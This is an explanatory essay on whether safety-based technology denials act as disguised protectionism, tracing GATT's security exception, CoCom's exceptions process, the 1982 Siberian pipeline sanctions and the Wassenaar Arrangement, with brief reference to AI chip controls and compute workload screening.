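# Safety justifications as disguised protectionism in technology access regimes

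## How refusing technology on safety grounds can protect a supplier

Governments that control a dangerous technology usually restrict who can buy it. Since the late 1940s, groups of industrial states have withheld machine tools, nuclear equipment, rocket parts and computers from buyers they distrusted, and since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Such arrangements are technology access regimes, sets of rules by which holders of a technology decide who else may have it and for what use. A denial is a refusal under those rules to grant an export licence or to provide a service or computing time.

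Suppliers justify denials on safety or security grounds, arguing that the buyer might build a weapon or pass the item to someone who would. Refused buyers often reply that the danger is a pretext and that the suppliers are protecting their markets. They are accusing the suppliers of disguised protectionism, which is a restriction justified on safety or security grounds whose purpose or main effect is to shield the restricting side from competition.

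The same dispute could arise over AI computing power. A shared compute facility is a proposed internationally run pool of computing power, open to applicants from many states. Workload screening means reviewing a computing job, such as training a model, before or while it runs to decide whether to allow it. A screener who can reject a job as dangerous can also reject it because the applicant threatens an incumbent, a firm or state that already holds a strong position in that market or technology.

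The charge of protectionism seems odd at first, because denying exports reduces domestic producers' sales, while a tariff increases them. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) compares US firms whose Chinese customers were placed on Washington's export control lists with similar firms that had no such customers. The affected suppliers' shares had an abnormal return of −2.5 percent, a loss of $857 million for the average firm and $130 billion in total. Over the next three years, these suppliers did not make up the loss with new customers at home or in friendly countries.

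Anyone who alleges protectionism therefore has to explain how a refusal can be profitable. Part of the answer is that the party that gains from the refusal may not be the firm that loses the sale. The government decides on the licence, and it may want to help another home firm that competes with the buyer. The $130 billion figure does not include any gain to such firms.

### Licences, lists and cartels

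An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. Exporters need one mainly for items on a control list, a published catalogue of the goods, software and technology that a government considers sensitive. Many entries are dual-use items, which have civilian uses as well as military or otherwise dangerous ones. The European Union's list runs from nuclear materials to lasers, computers and marine equipment, according to *Dual-use export controls*, a summary on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex. Applicants must state the end user, the destination and the intended use. Even an unlisted dual-use item needs a licence if it is meant for a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

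Governments rarely draw up export control lists alone. Most sizeable exporting states belong to one or more supplier regimes, which are informal groups that agree on common control lists and guidelines. Each state still decides its own licences. The best-known regimes are the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group. The European Commission says the contents of the EU list come from decisions made in such groups.

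To a refused buyer, a supplier regime can look like a cartel, meaning a group of suppliers that jointly limits what it sells, or on what terms, where competition would have given buyers more. Competition law uses a narrower definition. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich market economies, defines a "hard core" cartel as competitors who fix prices, rig bids, restrict output or divide markets, but excludes arrangements that national law exempts or requires. A refusal that a government has ordered therefore doesn't count. In the economic sense, nearly every supplier regime that works is a cartel, including one whose members care only about preventing a war, so we can't infer a regime's motive from the fact that it is a cartel.

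### Four ways a refusal can pay

A supplier that refuses a sale gains most directly by keeping the buyer out of its own market. In a hypothetical case, a firm can sell a machine at a profit of 10 million. The buyer would then use the machine to enter the firm's market and take 4 million a year of the firm's profit for five years, or 20 million in total, ignoring interest. The firm is 10 million better off refusing than selling, even if the machine is harmless.

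The buyer may be unable to offer enough to make the sale worthwhile. *Selling Information to a Competitor* (Falconer, Ratha and colleagues, 2025) analyses a closely related problem, in which a firm holds information that would help a rival make better decisions. Suppose the information is worth ε to the buyer and costs the seller τε in lost business. The buyer will pay at most ε, so the seller's profit is at most (1 − τ)ε. Once τ reaches one, no price makes selling better than withholding. In the invented case, suppose the buyer wins customers by cutting prices, so that of the 20 million the seller loses, the buyer keeps 12 million and customers save the rest. The buyer will then pay at most 12 million for a machine whose sale costs the seller 20 million, which makes τ about 1.7. A deal can become possible again if the buyer also has valuable uses for the machine that don't harm the seller.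 The commercial motive for refusal is therefore strongest when the item is useful mainly for competing with the seller.

A whole economy can also gain from holding back a rival. *Sabotage as Industrial Policy* (Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman, 2024) models two trading countries, one of which can lower the other's productivity. If the rival becomes somewhat less productive but remains the cheaper producer, the first country just pays more for its imports. If the rival can no longer compete at all, production moves to the first country and its wages rise relative to the rival's, which can outweigh the loss from making the goods less efficiently. In the paper's calculations for semiconductors, partial sabotage would lower US real income and comprehensive sabotage would raise it. The model leaves out retaliation and learning over time, so the result is better evidence that a protectionist motive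 is coherent than that the policy would benefit the country using it. The model also implies that denying technology to a rival is a commercial mistake if the rival can still get enough of it to remain the cheaper producer.

Leaks usually come from other suppliers. If a rival firm would sell the machine anyway, the first seller's refusal costs it the sale and does not save its market:

| Seller's position (millions) | Profit on the sale | Loss to the new competitor | Total |
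|---|---|---|---|
| Sells | 10 | −20 | −10 |
| Refuses, and nobody else sells | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses, and a rival sells | 0 | −20 | −20 |

This happened to some of the US suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues found that revenues rose at foreign firms that supplied the listed Chinese companies and were outside the reach of US controls. Their example is ASML, the Dutch maker of the lithography machines that print chips. It sold more to the listed companies until the Dutch government, after years of American pressure, restricted its exports too.

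It is therefore important that suppliers refuse jointly. Two suppliers who would each lose 20 million might manage this on trust, since whichever sold anyway would earn 10 million and lose 20 million. Trust is harder when the loss is spread among more suppliers. If four share the threatened market equally, each stands to lose only 5 million, so a lone defector gains 5 million overall while the other three bear most of the damage. A no-undercut rule removes some of that temptation by committing members of the regime not to supply what another member has refused, at least not without consulting it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom, the committee through which Western states coordinated their export controls in the Cold War, finds that control lists tend to grow and that the resulting enforcement problems encourage suppliers to defect. A group with no market to protect would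 want the same rule, because one willing seller defeats a refusal made for safety just as thoroughly as one made for commercial reasons.

A refusal can also steer the buyer to the supplier's own product or service. A country that cannot buy the plant to make a fuel may have to keep buying the fuel, and a company that cannot buy chips may rent computing time from a firm that has them. The supplier gives up one sale in exchange for a series of later ones. This arrangement is often defensible, because the supplier keeps the sensitive equipment and can stop providing the service. It looks more like protectionism when the supplier also charges monopoly prices for the service and objects to anyone else offering it.

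The third source of gain is exemption. If a state declares a capability too dangerous for foreign firms but lets its own firms keep using and selling it, those firms gain a market without foreign rivals. *Regulatory Protectionism and the Law of International Trade* (Sykes, 1999) describes the equivalent for imports, in which a country bans a preservative in foreign food but allows it in its own. The natural remedy is even-handedness, which requires a state to match restrictions on outsiders with comparable restrictions on its own firms. The rules cannot be identical, though, because a government can inspect and prosecute a firm on its own territory but has no such control over a foreign army's contractor. A difference in treatment needs explaining when it goes beyond this difference in control.

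Finally, a government can trade the licence for a commercial concession, such as a lower tariff or the opening of a market. This suggests a motive other than safety, because a lower tariff does nothing to make a dangerous item safer, whereas inspections or a promise not to re-export would address the danger itself. The U.S. Code's *Export Controls Act of 2018*, which sets out how Washington licenses dual-use exports, forbids any fee for submitting or considering an application. That rules out the crudest version of the trade, charging the applicant, but the clause does not mention concessions between governments.

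All four gains shrink if the refused buyer can build a substitute. In the invented case, a refusal that delays the buyer by two years saves the supplier 8 million but forgoes a sale worth 10 million. The Network Law Review calls this the paradox of protectionism, because denying competitors a superior technology may give them the reason to develop their own. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) offers two precedents. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption as a munition, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and by 2000 Washington had largely dismantled the controls. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the Americans. A supplier acting in its commercial interest would therefore refuse only what the buyer could not soon replace. A supplier worried about weapons would do the same, which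 makes it hard to infer a supplier's motive from what it refuses to sell.

### Purpose and effect

The definition of disguised protectionism covers measures with a protectionist purpose *or* main effect, and a measure can have one without the other. A minister who refuses to share technology out of a sincere fear that it will be used to build a weapon may accidentally give the home industry a monopoly. A refusal intended to secure that monopoly may also happen to prevent a weapon from being built.

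Sykes, who writes about rules on imports, defines regulatory protectionism by a rule's effects and necessity rather than its motives. It is any cost disadvantage that a rule imposes on foreign firms by discriminating against them, or in a way that is unnecessary to achieve a genuine, nonprotectionist objective. It need not be deliberate, since officials may have overlooked the effect on trade. A rule that costs foreign firms more is not always protectionist. A strict emissions standard may cost foreign carmakers more per car because they sell fewer cars in that country, but it is not protectionist if it applies to everyone and no less restrictive measure would clean the air as well. A formally neutral rule can still be protectionist. Sykes's example is the European ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle, which the United States called disguised protectionism. The World Trade Organization,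 which rules on trade disputes between its members, found that the ban was not reasonably necessary to protect health.

The test applies less easily to export denials. Judges can ask scientists about hormone residues, but the evidence about a foreign weapons programme is usually secret. Trade law also has a separate exception for measures that a state takes to protect its essential security interests.

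Mixed motives are to be expected. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle published his "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulation, named after two groups that both wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales. According to Econlib, an economics website, Baptists thought Sunday drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted legal sellers closed for the day. The bootleggers' money alone might not have secured the ban, so they needed the Baptists' moral case. Yandle notes in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that others have since applied the idea to subjects as different as antitrust and the North American trade agreement. It also fits export denials well. A coalition of defence officials and threatened manufacturers will last longer than either group would alone, and the manufacturers' involvement does not make the officials wrong.

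American export control law combines security and commercial aims. The *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* lists strengthening the US defence industrial base as a purpose of control, alongside preventing weapons proliferation and terrorism. It also declares that national security requires American leadership in science and manufacturing. That clause mostly restrains refusals, since under it officials must weigh the effect on US competitiveness before they impose a control. The licensing rules, however, require officials to deny a licence when an export would significantly harm the defence industrial base, for instance by reducing the employment of Americans whose skills are needed to keep making a defence product. The government can therefore refuse a sale because of its domestic effects, even if the buyer poses no threat.

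Observers describe the same policy in different ways. *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, finds two objectives in the American chip rules, technological leadership and the denial of military uses, and refers to technological protectionism. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) answers Chinese complaints by pointing out that the statutes and the official rationale still centre on military technology. *More than Protectionism* (2025) argues that standard economic theories cannot explain the scope and intensity of the US measures. This last argument is the most useful against the claim that the measures are purely protectionist, because a policy that costs the home economy more than any protectionist would pay must have another aim, though protection may still be one of its aims.

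### Five questions to put to a denial

Motives are mixed and mostly hidden, so it is better to examine a denial's effects and how the refuser reached the decision. Five questions cover most of this.

1. Who gains commercially? The answer should name a firm or an industry and one of the four mechanisms. If nobody gains, the charge fails. If somebody does, the charge is merely possible, as the emissions standard shows.

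2. Can the item be had elsewhere? Foreign availability, the fact that a refused buyer can get a comparable item from another source, weakens the safety case. The U.S. Code itself concedes that controls by one country on widely available items are generally less effective, and the Congressional Research Service, in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, adds that they can put US firms at a disadvantage. But availability weakens the protectionist explanation too, since a lone refusal does not save the market either. It tells most against a refuser who keeps saying no after others have begun to sell.

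3. Are like cases treated alike, including the refuser's own firms? A useful comparison is between two buyers who pose a similar danger, only one of whom competes with the refuser.

4. Would a narrower measure meet the danger? A supplier might sell a less capable version, insist on inspections, or refuse one customer instead of a whole country. Licensing systems already allow for this. An individual authorisation under the EU rules covers a single exporter and a single end user, so a government that refuses an entire country has chosen to be broad and ought to be able to say why.

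5. Who decides, and on what stated reasons? It matters whether the incumbent's own staff advise on the refusal, and whether the reasons are specific enough for someone to check. US law promises applicants the reason for a denial. The applicant, however, is normally the exporter, and the foreign buyer, who is the one likely to cry protectionism, may never see it.

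## The security exception in trade law, 1947–1986

In October 1947, 23 governments signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty on which the World Trade Organization (WTO) is now based. Article XI generally forbids members to restrict exports to one another through licences, and Article I requires each member to treat all the others alike. A government that denies a machine to one member while selling it to the rest therefore breaks the rules unless it is covered by the relevant exception, Article XXI, known as the security exception.

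### What Article XXI permits

The security exception in GATT's *The Text of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (1986) has three paragraphs. Paragraph (a) lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (c) lets states carry out their United Nations obligations to keep the peace. Most of the argument concerns paragraph (b), which allows a state to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in three circumstances. The action may relate to fissionable materials, which are used to make nuclear weapons, or to trade in arms or in other goods that "directly or indirectly" supplies a military establishment. The state may also act in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

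Controls on dual-use exports fit best under the arms-trade clause, which has had little scholarly attention (Ikeda (2023), *A Proposed Interpretation of GATT Article XXI (b) (ii)*). In 1947 one of the drafters asked whether a state could withhold iron ore that would go to ordinary smelters and end up in another country's weapons. The answer was yes, if the exporting state was satisfied that the transaction served to supply a military establishment, "immediately or ultimately". The GATT secretariat's guide to the article records the exchange (reprinted in D'Amato (1995), *National Security Provisions of the GATT Treaty as Applied to Economic Embargoes*). In 1946 Clair Wilcox, the State Department economist who led the American negotiators, had described the clause more narrowly, as covering specific shipments that would actually supply an army, such as the scrap metal that Japan's military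 bought before the war. Neither account obviously covers a refusal to equip a whole civilian industry because its growth might one day support an army.

### How the clause lost its proviso

The GATT was part of a larger plan for an International Trade Organization (ITO), and its security clause comes from drafts of the ITO's charter. Americans wrote the first version after a dispute between departments in Washington, which Pinchis-Paulsen (2019) reconstructs from the archives in *Trade Multilateralism and U.S. National Security*. The War and Navy Departments wanted freedom to restrict imports to preserve industries needed in wartime, such as synthetic rubber, and to stop any shipment to Russia at any time. The State Department resisted. Wilcox warned that special interests in every other country would wrap themselves in "the mantle of national defense", and officials suggested maintaining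 war industries with subsidies instead. They also chose the words "emergency in international relations" over "international emergency" so that no government could claim the exception during a world depression.

At a conference in London in November 1946, the British delegation worried that states would abuse the charter's general exceptions and proposed a condition on all of them. John Leddy, a State Department negotiator, thought it unnecessary. He argued that nobody could draft an exception that bad faith could not get around, and that an injured member could complain anyway. The condition was included despite his objection, and the New York draft of March 1947 listed the security clauses with the other general exceptions, under a proviso that ruled out "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries in the same conditions and any "disguised restriction on international trade".

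The proviso covered security for only a few months. On 4 July 1947 the United States proposed moving the security clauses to a separate article that would apply to the whole charter. The second of two blog posts entitled *The Drafting History of GATT Article XXI* compares the drafts and shows that the American text dropped the proviso and added the word "consider", allowing a state to take any action "which it may consider to be necessary".

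Delegates discussed the clause in Geneva on 24 July. The first post of *The Drafting History of GATT Article XXI* reproduces the exchange. The Dutch delegate, Speekenbrink, said he had read the emergency clause many times without understanding it, and feared "a very big loophole in the whole Charter". Arguing against his own country's interest, he said that because no peace treaties had yet been signed, the Netherlands might declare an emergency and build up its farming behind trade barriers, whatever the charter required.

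Leddy answered that the limit was mainly one of timing. The Americans had in mind the two years before they entered the Second World War, when they were still at peace but already controlled trade rigidly. He said nobody could deny a state the right to determine its own security interests, but the text must not be so broad that countries would adopt measures with a commercial purpose "under the guise of security". The secretariat's guide, citing a correction to the transcript, also quotes him as saying that the drafters wanted to prevent "protection for maintaining industries". The chairman added that the atmosphere inside the ITO would be "the only efficient guarantee" against the abuses Speekenbrink feared.

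Leddy was explaining the older wording, but the United States had proposed the new text almost three weeks earlier. His statement is therefore good evidence of what the United States wanted the exception to prevent, but weaker evidence that the new text would prevent it, because both changes removed protection against abuse.

The loss of the proviso mattered most to a refused buyer. Under the New York draft, the buyer's government could have objected that the supplier was selling the same machine to an equally dangerous country, or that the refusal was a disguised trade restriction. Article XXI contains neither test, though the proviso survives in Article XX, which covers aims such as health and conservation. Hahn's *Vital Interests and the Law of GATT* (1991) draws the same conclusion about discriminatory abuse.

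The word "considers" in Article XXI also weakened the test of necessity. A health measure under Article XX must be necessary, so an outsider can ask whether a milder one would have worked. Article XXI relies instead on the acting state's own opinion of what is necessary. This makes it hard to challenge a supplier for refusing a whole country when it could have refused one customer.

The remaining protections were the list of circumstances and the complaint procedure, now Article XXIII. Under that procedure, a member can seek redress for the loss of an expected benefit even if nobody has broken a rule. A delegate explained in 1947 that a member harmed by a measure under the security clause could not call it a violation but could still seek redress. Because of that assurance, Australia dropped its objection to the clause on fissionable materials.

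### Self-judging or reviewable

Lawyers still disagree about what this history implies. The United States maintains that Article XXI is self-judging, meaning that the state invoking it interprets it without outside review. Some scholars, including Raj Bhala, agree, basing their case on the words "it considers". The best archival support is an American summary, dated 15 September 1947, of the Geneva changes, which the blog post *More GATT Article XXI Negotiating History* brought to light. According to the summary, the new wording made clear that members could apply the security exceptions "as they themselves determine".

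*The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (Kho, McNamara and colleagues, 2024) reports that most WTO members take the opposite view, and that every WTO panel to consider the question has agreed with them. In their view, a state has wide discretion over what its security requires, but a panel can check whether the action falls within one of the three circumstances. Pinchis-Paulsen finds the same division in papers that the American negotiators prepared after the ITO charter was finished in 1948. The invoking state would decide what its interests were and what was necessary, while others would decide, as a question of fact, whether a listed circumstance existed. Hahn cites a 1947 analysis in which the US Tariff Commission noted the "complete freedom of action" that the clause gave members, but expected charges of protectionist abuse to go to the organisation for a decision.

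None of these papers settles the matter, since all are American and the agreement had other signatories. The September summary also listed what the negotiators had won in response to critics at home, including the Senate Finance Committee, so the negotiators had a reason to stress American freedom of action. The reading that makes use of the exception reviewable fits the drafting better, because officials are unlikely to have taken such care to exclude depressions from a clause that any government could interpret as it liked.

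Panel review of security claims offers limited help against disguised protectionism. A panel could reject an import quota imposed in peacetime to save a factory. But if a supplier refused to sell a machine with an obvious military use, the panel would confirm that use and might never consider who profits from the refusal. Some commentators would close this gap by reading a duty of good faith into Article XXI.

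### The early tests

The first complaint came in 1949, when Czechoslovakia objected that the United States was discriminating against it in export licensing. The United States relied on the arms-trade clause. It said its security controls covered a narrow group of goods with military uses, but cited paragraph (a) in refusing to name the most strategic ones. The Czechoslovak delegate replied that nobody knew what the American idea of war materials covered. The members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1, with three abstentions.

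In a 1983 memorandum that D'Amato also reprinted, Sherman Unger, the U.S. Commerce Department's general counsel, gave a broader account of the controls. He wrote that the early Western embargoes had covered common industrial raw materials, to hold back economies that could support an army. Czechoslovakia was one of the targets. The vote is therefore poor evidence that the controls met the terms of the clause.

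Sweden came closer to Speekenbrink's example in November 1975, when it imposed a quota on imports of certain footwear from all countries. The government argued that the decline of domestic production threatened its plans for economic defence, and that it needed a minimum capacity in vital industries to meet basic needs in a war or other emergency. The argument had some merit, since soldiers need boots and a neutral country cannot count on allied factories. But the emergency clause covers action taken *in time of* war or emergency, and Sweden was preparing for a future one. The government claimed only to be acting in the spirit of Article XXI.

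Sweden could have kept its shoe factories open with a narrower measure, a subsidy. GATT rules allow governments to subsidise their own producers, an approach the State Department suggested in 1946, whereas a quota shelters producers from all foreign competitors, including those in friendly countries. Many delegations doubted that the Swedish measure was justified and reserved their rights, and Sweden ended the quotas on leather and plastic shoes in July 1977. Hahn argues that Article XXI does not cover preserving industries at all, whether they make shoes or dual-use high technology. The Swedish quotas remain the clearest case of suspected protectionism from the period, and they restricted imports rather than exports.

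After Argentina's attack on the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the European Community, Canada and Australia suspended imports from Argentina. The Community's representative told the GATT Council, the members' standing body, that such measures required "neither notification, justification nor approval". The three lifted the measures in June, but Argentina pressed for an interpretation of Article XXI. The members instead decided on 30 November 1982 that states should inform the others of security measures "to the fullest extent possible", and confirmed that affected members kept their full rights under the agreement. Under paragraph (a) of the article, a state could still withhold whatever it considered sensitive. The decision set no test for telling a security measure from a commercial one.

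Nicaragua then brought two complaints against the United States, with very different results. In 1983 the United States cut Nicaragua's share of its sugar import quota and gave the difference to El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica. It invoked no exception and did not try to defend the cut in GATT terms. A panel found in 1984 that the cut broke the rules on sharing out quotas. American sugar growers had little to gain from the cut, because the sugar still came from abroad. The cut was meant to put pressure on a government, so it was coercive but not obviously protectionist.

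In May 1985 the United States banned nearly all trade with Nicaragua, and this time it invoked the emergency clause of Article XXI. Several delegations doubted that so small a country could threaten American security, and India's representative wanted a state to show "a genuine nexus" between its security interests and its trade measure. The United States at first opposed a panel, but after months of negotiation it accepted one whose mandate barred it from examining "the validity of or motivation for" the American use of the article.

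The panel reported in October 1986 that it could find the United States neither in compliance with its obligations nor in breach of them. It also declined to decide whether a measure under Article XXI could entitle the injured country to redress, the remedy that delegates had promised in 1947. Nicaragua would not support the report, and the members never adopted it. The embargo lasted until 1990. The case left open whether Article XXI is self-judging, but showed that a powerful defendant could prevent a panel from considering the question.

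### Why so few cases arose

The WTO counts 316 disputes under the GATT, and only a handful involved security. Unger's memorandum suggests that one reason is that most of the countries American security controls targeted were communist states outside the agreement, which had no right to complain, while Western buyers were rarely refused. Winning a dispute also brought little benefit, since members almost never authorised retaliation. Before 1982, governments saw no duty to report security measures.

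Governments also held back from using the exception. According to a 1958 State Department memorandum quoted by Pinchis-Paulsen, no member had invoked the emergency clause in ten years, even during the Korean War and the Suez crisis. A state that stretched the exception could expect others to do the same, as Unger warned his own government. An industry that wanted protection from imports could instead seek temporary barriers under Article XIX, which allows them when a surge of imports causes serious injury, though trading partners may respond with barriers of their own. But the small number of cases is weak evidence that refusals were honest, because a licence quietly denied to a non-member would never have reached the GATT.

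The United States argued in a recent WTO case that the chairman's remark about "atmosphere" showed that the drafters were relying on political pressure rather than legal review. Pinchis-Paulsen replies that the atmosphere of the ITO would have included its complaint procedure and the habits that grew up around it. The American draft of 1946 let a party take a ruling on the security clauses to the International Court of Justice without the organisation's consent, a right that the War Department's representative had pressed for. But the US Congress would not accept the ITO, and it never came into being. The GATT kept the security exception without the organisation whose atmosphere was supposed to restrain its use.

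The remark also rested on the assumptions that the refused country would be a member and that the refusing state would care what the other members thought. Sweden, a small exporter criticized by its trading partners, dropped most of its shoe quotas in under two years, although the record does not establish that the criticism was the reason. The United States kept its embargo on Nicaragua for five years despite similar criticism.

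## From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement, 1949–2026

The American export controls that Czechoslovakia challenged at the GATT in 1949 soon became part of a joint Western system. In November of that year the United States and its allies agreed to form the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in January 1950 and met in Paris. It started with seven members and grew to include West Germany, Japan and most of NATO. CoCom had no treaty, and the US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, doubts that the members ever put their agreement in writing. American money held them together at first. US law provided for ending aid to countries that shipped restricted goods to communist states, although Washington never did so.

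### CoCom's lists and exceptions

CoCom kept a munitions list, an atomic energy list and an industrial list. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which covered dual-use items such as jet engines and computers. Members embargoed the most sensitive of these, limited the quantities of others, and monitored how buyers used the rest.

A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item needed a one-time permission called an exception. It applied to its own government, which took the case to CoCom's weekly meeting, where any member could block it. This was stricter than a no-undercut rule, because a member could veto an ally's sale without having refused a similar one itself. A government could still defy the committee by declaring a national interest, but a State Department official counted only about 12 such cases in 30 years.

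CoCom members also had to agree unanimously to add items to the control lists or remove them. *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, a 1987 report by a panel of the US National Academies, accepted this rule for additions but criticised it for removals, because one objector could preserve a control that the other members no longer believed in and might then enforce laxly.

### Who obtained exceptions

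The United States argued for the strictest embargo and was also the largest applicant for exceptions to it. Its allies called this hypocrisy. French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that a member without a product would veto a rival's sale until it had developed the product itself, and then change its mind. The Office's figures allow a comparison between American requests and everyone else's:

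| Requests from | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1976 | 432 | 0 | 7 | 18 | 95% |
| Other members, 1976 | 452 | 36 | 29 | 83 | 75% |
| United States, 1977 | 358 | 0 | 5 | 55 | 86% |
| Other members, 1977 | 478 | 31 | 39 | 121 | 71% |

From 1974 to 1977 CoCom refused 101 requests. None came from the United States, although it made about two-fifths of all requests. In 1977 the United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that failed.

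These numbers have an innocent explanation. American officials applied the same criteria to their own exporters before sending a case to Paris, so the American requests they would have vetoed never reached the committee. A fair test would add the applications that Washington rejected at home, which the CoCom figures leave out. The large American share of exceptions is easier to explain, because computers made up 63 percent of the value of approved exceptions in 1977 and American firms were the preferred or only suppliers of many of those computers.

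The allies had a better case on delay, which can lose a competitor a contract just as a veto can. CoCom's rules called for a decision within 18 days, with extensions, and the United States had the worst record of meeting them. Congress's auditors examined 76 foreign requests from 1977 and found that the American delegation often could not explain the delays.

American re-export rules added to the suspicion. A French firm that had bought a controlled American item needed a new licence from the US Commerce Department before reselling it, as if it were an American company. French officials complained that Washington could hold up French sales while American multinationals supplied the same market from their European subsidiaries. The National Academies panel found strong opposition to the rules in every country it visited, but thought it was out of proportion to the burden, partly because many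 foreign firms ignored the rules.

Individual cases support the charge of protectionism less than the allies supposed. In 1978 President Carter refused the American firm Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS, and the contract went to a French firm. In 1975 the United States and Britain objected to a $600 million nuclear power plant that West Germany's Kraftwerk Union planned to build in Kaliningrad, because the Soviet Union had not accepted international inspection. Many Germans suspected that Washington was acting for Westinghouse, which had beaten the German firm to reactor sales in Spain and Yugoslavia. But a CoCom refusal would also have made it harder for Westinghouse to sell reactors to the Soviet Union.

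The National Academies panel looked for evidence, especially on its visits to Europe and Asia, that the United States had used the exceptions process for unfair commercial advantage, and found none. The finding is a little weaker because the panel was American, but the panel was questioning the competitors who had the most reason to give an example.

German and French officials admitted a commercial motive most plainly. They said that companies watched one another for breaches of the embargo and were wary of selling the Soviet Union their latest technology because they did not want to create competitors. The officials saw this as a useful supplement to CoCom, and the French considered it a more effective deterrent.

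### The gas pipeline, 1981–1982

The quarrel over re-export rules reached its peak over a pipeline planned to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. On 30 December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, President Reagan banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), this stopped General Electric from exporting patented rotors for compressors that European firms had contracted to supply. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American technology under licence. AEG-Kanis in West Germany, John Brown in Britain and Nuovo Pignone in Italy all held General Electric licences. The Congressional Research Service noted that Alsthom-Atlantique in France also held one and was the only one of the four that could make the rotors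 itself.

European governments told their firms to go ahead. In August a French freighter left Le Havre with three compressors, and in response Washington cut off American goods and technology to the manufacturers, Dresser France and Creusot-Loire (*Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S.*). The British government objected that the Americans were still selling grain to the Soviet Union while their allies bore the cost of the sanctions. A minister told the House of Lords that this was not "even-handed treatment" (Hansard, 1982).

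The interagency document *Papers for SIG-IEP Circulation* summarises the American reply, which was strategic. Dependence on Soviet gas would make Europe vulnerable, and the hard currency Moscow earned would strengthen the Soviet economy and let it buy more high technology with strategic uses. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982) reported that the Europeans saw the gas as a fairly cheap substitute for uncertain Middle Eastern oil, and the equipment orders as a way to relieve unemployment.

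It is hard to find an American firm that the sanctions protected. General Electric lost its own sales almost six months before its licensees did. The June extension is more suspicious because it kept Alsthom from taking over the rotor business that General Electric had been forced to give up, but it did not return any of that business to General Electric. Reagan spared American farmers the cost of his policy by allowing grain sales, which was unfair to the allies, but the farmers did not compete with firms like John Brown.

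Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982. In return, the allies agreed to a thorough review of East-West trade, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*. The United States had also proposed adding oil and gas equipment to the CoCom list. CoCom required unanimity, so any ally could block the addition, just as Washington could block European sales.

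### Wassenaar's looser rules

CoCom lost its target when the Soviet Union collapsed. Its 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and agreed on one in December 1995, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. The new supplier regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and dual-use technology. Its 42 members include Russia, India, Mexico and South Africa, but not China.

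In the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document (1996), the members declare that they will not target any country or bloc, which had been CoCom's purpose, and will not obstruct genuine civilian trade. They still need consensus to change the common lists, but each government issues licences at its own discretion, and no member can veto another's sale.

Wassenaar members exchange information instead. A government that refuses to export a sensitive item to a non-member tells the other members, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60. Another member can still approve the same sale, but if it does so within three years of the refusal, it must notify all members within 60 days. The second government has no duty to consult the first and can report the licence after granting it, so the requirement falls short of a no-undercut rule.

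### Could Wassenaar work as a cartel?

One of the five questions from the opening section is who gains commercially. A protectionist refusal works only if the other suppliers refuse too, and Wassenaar does not oblige them to. A government that denies an export of a sensitive item notifies the 41 other members of the intended recipient, the quantity and the stated use, which might even help one of them make the sale instead. Members promise to keep this information confidential, and there is no evidence that any has passed it to its exporters. Still, a cartel would be very unlikely to design such a rule. American Machinist, a trade magazine for an industry whose products CoCom controlled, saw no useful purpose in Wassenaar as an export control.

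The refused buyer can also turn to another member or to a supplier outside the arrangement. China is the largest potential outside supplier.

It is harder to establish whether members treat like cases alike. The lists describe items by their technical characteristics, which leaves little room to single out a buyer. Any discrimination would occur in licensing, where governments decide separately and exchange the details in confidence. The arrangement is also one-sided by design, because its denial notices concern only exports to non-members and its founding document does not restrict what members' own firms may build or use.

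Listing an item is a fairly narrow measure because governments can still license its sale. EU states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, about 3 percent of the EU's goods exports, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). The controls are therefore far from an embargo, although the total cannot be used to identify buyers who were unable to get the goods.

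Wassenaar does badly on who decides and why. Denial notices include a reason, but they go to the other suppliers, and the founding document gives a refused buyer no right to see the reason or answer it. The buyer's government is also unlikely to be a member. Members consider whether an applicant makes or exports arms or industrial equipment, and they admit new members by consensus.

Wassenaar alone is therefore too loose to limit supply as a cartel does. It could still help a smaller group of suppliers that wanted to limit supply, because it gives them a common list and regular meetings.

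### Do the lists preserve a technological lead?

States outside the supplier regimes make the broader charge that the lists exist to keep members ahead, and some have taken it to the United Nations. Members wouldn't need to collude over particular sales to do this, since a common list that slows every buyer's progress would be enough.

The charge was correct as a description of CoCom. One of CoCom's criteria for listing an item was that communist countries had a deficiency in it that hindered their arms production and that they were unlikely to overcome within a reasonable period. NATO relied on superior technology to offset the larger Soviet forces, so the declared military purpose was to preserve a lead. The early embargoes also covered ordinary raw materials, as the Commerce Department acknowledged in the memorandum that D'Amato reprinted. The military purpose of embargoing these was much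 more remote. Preserving a lead becomes protectionist if suppliers do it where the lead no longer matters to defence, or if they widen the lead for the sake of their markets.

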